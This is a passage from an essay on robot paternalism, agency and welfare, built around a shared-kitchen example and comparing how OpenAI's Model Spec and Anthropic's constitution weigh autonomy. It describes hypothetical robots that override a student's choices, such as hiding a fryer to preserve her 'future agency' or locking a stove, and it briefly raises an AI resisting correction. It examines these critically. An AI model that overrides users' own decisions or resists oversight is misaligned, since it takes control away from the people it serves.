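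With agency as a constraint, the robot may not lock the stove, however large its estimate is, but it may still remind her what time it is. The constraint can also allow the robot to protect her from dangers she doesn't know about. If she reaches for a pan without realising that the handle is scalding, the robot can push it away, because she never decided to burn her hand. The hard cases are those where she understands the danger and the harm would be severe. A strict constraint then requires the robot to stand by. Most people would want an exception, but making one again requires deciding how much harm is enough to justify intervening.

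A robot whose only objective is a person's agency can still be paternalistic, even though it has no view about what is good for her, because it can interfere for the sake of her future agency. Suppose a student can make eight different dishes, which gives her $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of control over dinner. One of them needs the deep fryer. If she uses it, there is a 10% chance of a burn that keeps her out of the kitchen for the rest of term and leaves her with 0 bits. Her expected control over later dinners is then $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ bits. If the robot hides the fryer, she has seven dishes left, or about 2.81 bits, so the robot hides it. A parent might give the same reason for forbidding a teenager to ride a motorbike.

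Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, so paternalism is an obvious danger. They respond by distinguishing consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help align her immediate actions with her own longer-term goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. They add that rejecting paternalism doesn't mean satisfying every preference, appropriate or not. Some people may want a system that just follows instructions, and others must be free to choose one that holds them to their plans.

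This works fairly well for the student with the exam. If she had asked the robot on Sunday to lock the stove at eleven on Wednesday, locking it would carry out her own decision. The robot would still need to know what to do if she changed her mind at half past ten, but she could settle that in advance too, for instance by asking for a ten-minute delay instead of a lock. However, her consent doesn't cover the nine others who share the stove, and Bob never agreed to a fence. Consent can justify much of what a personal assistant does for its user, but far less of what a shared robot does to everyone around it.

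### When someone's goals harm others

Another student thinks the one with the nut allergy is exaggerating, and he wants to slip ground nuts into her soup to prove it. Under the definition, the robot protects agency "in service of" the group's welfare. His success would lower that welfare, so the robot has no duty to protect his ability to reach this goal. If the definition required protecting everyone's agency without qualification, it would be hard to explain why the robot shouldn't pass him the nuts.

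Alamdari and colleagues briefly consider unwanted goals in *Be Considerate*. They suggest that the acting agent could give a negative weight to options that end in states it doesn't like. In their example, a deer can eat the plants in a vegetable garden, and the agent might build a fence to stop it. The method would also let a robot hide the ground nuts. But in the example, the acting agent's own dislikes determine which options get a negative weight. This is acceptable for a deer, but alarming if the option belongs to a person who is merely in the robot's way.

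If agency is a part of welfare, the robot counts the poisoner's freedom as a small benefit and the victim's illness as a very large harm, so it hides the nuts. Adding up welfare protects people less reliably from petty cruelty by a large group. Suppose nine students want the robot to keep serving the tenth a dish she hates, because her expression makes them laugh. If the joke adds 2 to each of their welfare and takes 15 from hers, the total rises by 3. Subtracting another 2 for her loss of control over her own dinner still leaves a gain of 1. The capability approach can exclude the joke, because it values opportunities that people have reason to value, but the robot would then need a way to tell good reasons from bad ones.

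A constraint rules out the joke because what she eats is hers to decide. The robot may not serve her the dish, however many people would laugh. The constraint doesn't protect the poisoner's choice, because what goes into another person's soup isn't his to decide. But a constraint on the robot's own conduct doesn't by itself require the robot to stop him. That requirement has to come from the welfare part of the objective. The robot may hide the nuts because doing so takes away nothing that was his to decide.

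In the garden, this arrangement forbids the agent to trample Alice's flowers even if her coefficient is 0. If Bob has a right of way, the agent may not build even a cheap fence across it. Otherwise, the agent uses the totals to decide whether a fence is worth building. This seems closer to how people would argue about a real garden than any choice of $\alpha_2$, but someone has to settle the right of way first.

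A robot that cares only about agency would stop the poisoning, because the poisoner would gain far less agency than his victim would lose. If we measure agency by the number of results each person can bring about, going from eight to nine gives him 0.17 bits, while serious illness might take all 3 of hers. But if he only wants to be able to oversalt her soup every night, and this takes away one of her eight possible dishes, he gains 0.17 bits and she loses 0.19, so the two nearly cancel, although she may be miserable. The same problem arises with Alice's flowers. An intact garden is only one of the many goals she might have, so a measure that ignores how much she cares about each goal will miss most of her loss.

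The constraint handles these cases best. It stops the robot from managing people's lives but does not protect someone who wants to harm others. It also depends the most on outside judgment, because somebody has to decide what falls within each person's sphere. And by Sen's argument, the robot will sometimes have to leave everyone with an outcome they all like less than some alternative.

### Evidence that people value taking part

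If people care about making decisions as well as about the results, a robot that acts for them will leave out something they value even when it gets the results right. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment with AI representatives. The researchers asked 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics. Each person went through three processes in random order.

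In one process, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people, while another AI wrote the policy. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for her in the discussion. In the remaining process, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the policy itself, based on her answers and four mock interviews.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they took part directly, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. The agents therefore recovered part of the satisfaction people lost by not taking part themselves. Anthis and colleagues put this share at 68%, which matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire. The standardised differences from the direct comparison of the three processes imply about 58%.

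The data don't support poor representation as an explanation for the remaining gap. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. These judgements explained virtually none of the gap when the researchers controlled for them. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder for them, leaned more towards being represented.

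This is decent evidence, though not proof, that people value taking part for its own sake. Nothing else the researchers measured explained the gap either, so the cause could be something they didn't measure, such as the pleasure of a lively conversation. Participants also changed their own allocations more after taking part directly (15.4 percentage points on average) than after an agent spoke for them (13.9). Some may have liked the chance to reconsider, which a representative can't do for them.

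The difference was also modest, and not everyone shared the preference. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between taking part and being represented. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in a live discussion. Participants were evenly split on how being represented would compare with a discussion among humans, though none of them had tried the human version.

A designer who counts agency as part of welfare could use results like these to help decide how much weight to give it. The weight would be low in this case, and a robot could justify a lot of interference with a small benefit. But these people were giving their views on a policy budget. A student may care far more about having a say over her own dinner, or over whether she ever cooks again, and a satisfaction score from one setting is weak evidence about the other.

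Representation can also make people's agency unequal. Anthis and colleagues varied each agent's instructions in 5,947 discussions among AI agents that represented simulated people. Agents pulled the final budget closer to their own person's wishes when they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative or stated preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. If the students sent agents to negotiate over the kitchen, a student who knew how to instruct hers or could pay for a better one would get more of what she wanted.

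### How two developers weigh autonomy and welfare

Developers of the most widely used models already face these conflicts, and they publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec is based on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care.

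Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what these values mean. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. This list includes much of what Alamdari and colleagues ask for.

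The main difference is who pursues the collective good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command, which combines the Spec with instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would dispute the result. OpenAI says this is because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. An agent that followed the welfare definition would judge for itself what was best for the group, which OpenAI does not want its models to do.

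A chain of command protects the autonomy of the people in it. When Bob asks an assistant for the quickest way to the exit, and that route crosses Alice's flowers, Alice is not part of the chain. Whether the assistant protects her flowers depends on how much weight it gives harm minimization and care against Bob's request.

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models includes an instruction, quoted by The Decoder, to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The *Glossary* on an unofficial site about the constitution defines autonomy as people's right to make informed decisions about things "within their life and purview". That phrase describes a private sphere much like the one in Sen's condition, and the word "informed" still allows for warning someone about a hot pan.

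Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. If users or the businesses that deploy Claude want something that conflicts with the wellbeing of third parties or society, Claude should try to act in the most beneficial way. This leaves more to the model's own judgement about welfare than OpenAI's chain of command does. But Anthropic also ranks safety above Claude's other priorities, which means Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, so it should not resist correction even if it is sure that resisting would raise total welfare.

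Both companies therefore put limits on the pursuit of welfare that the definition doesn't contain. A contractor's safety code and a firm safety boundary are both limits of this kind. Within them, the models still have to weigh values against each other, and general statements of value don't help them much with close calls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about a cheap fence across Bob's path would be more useful.
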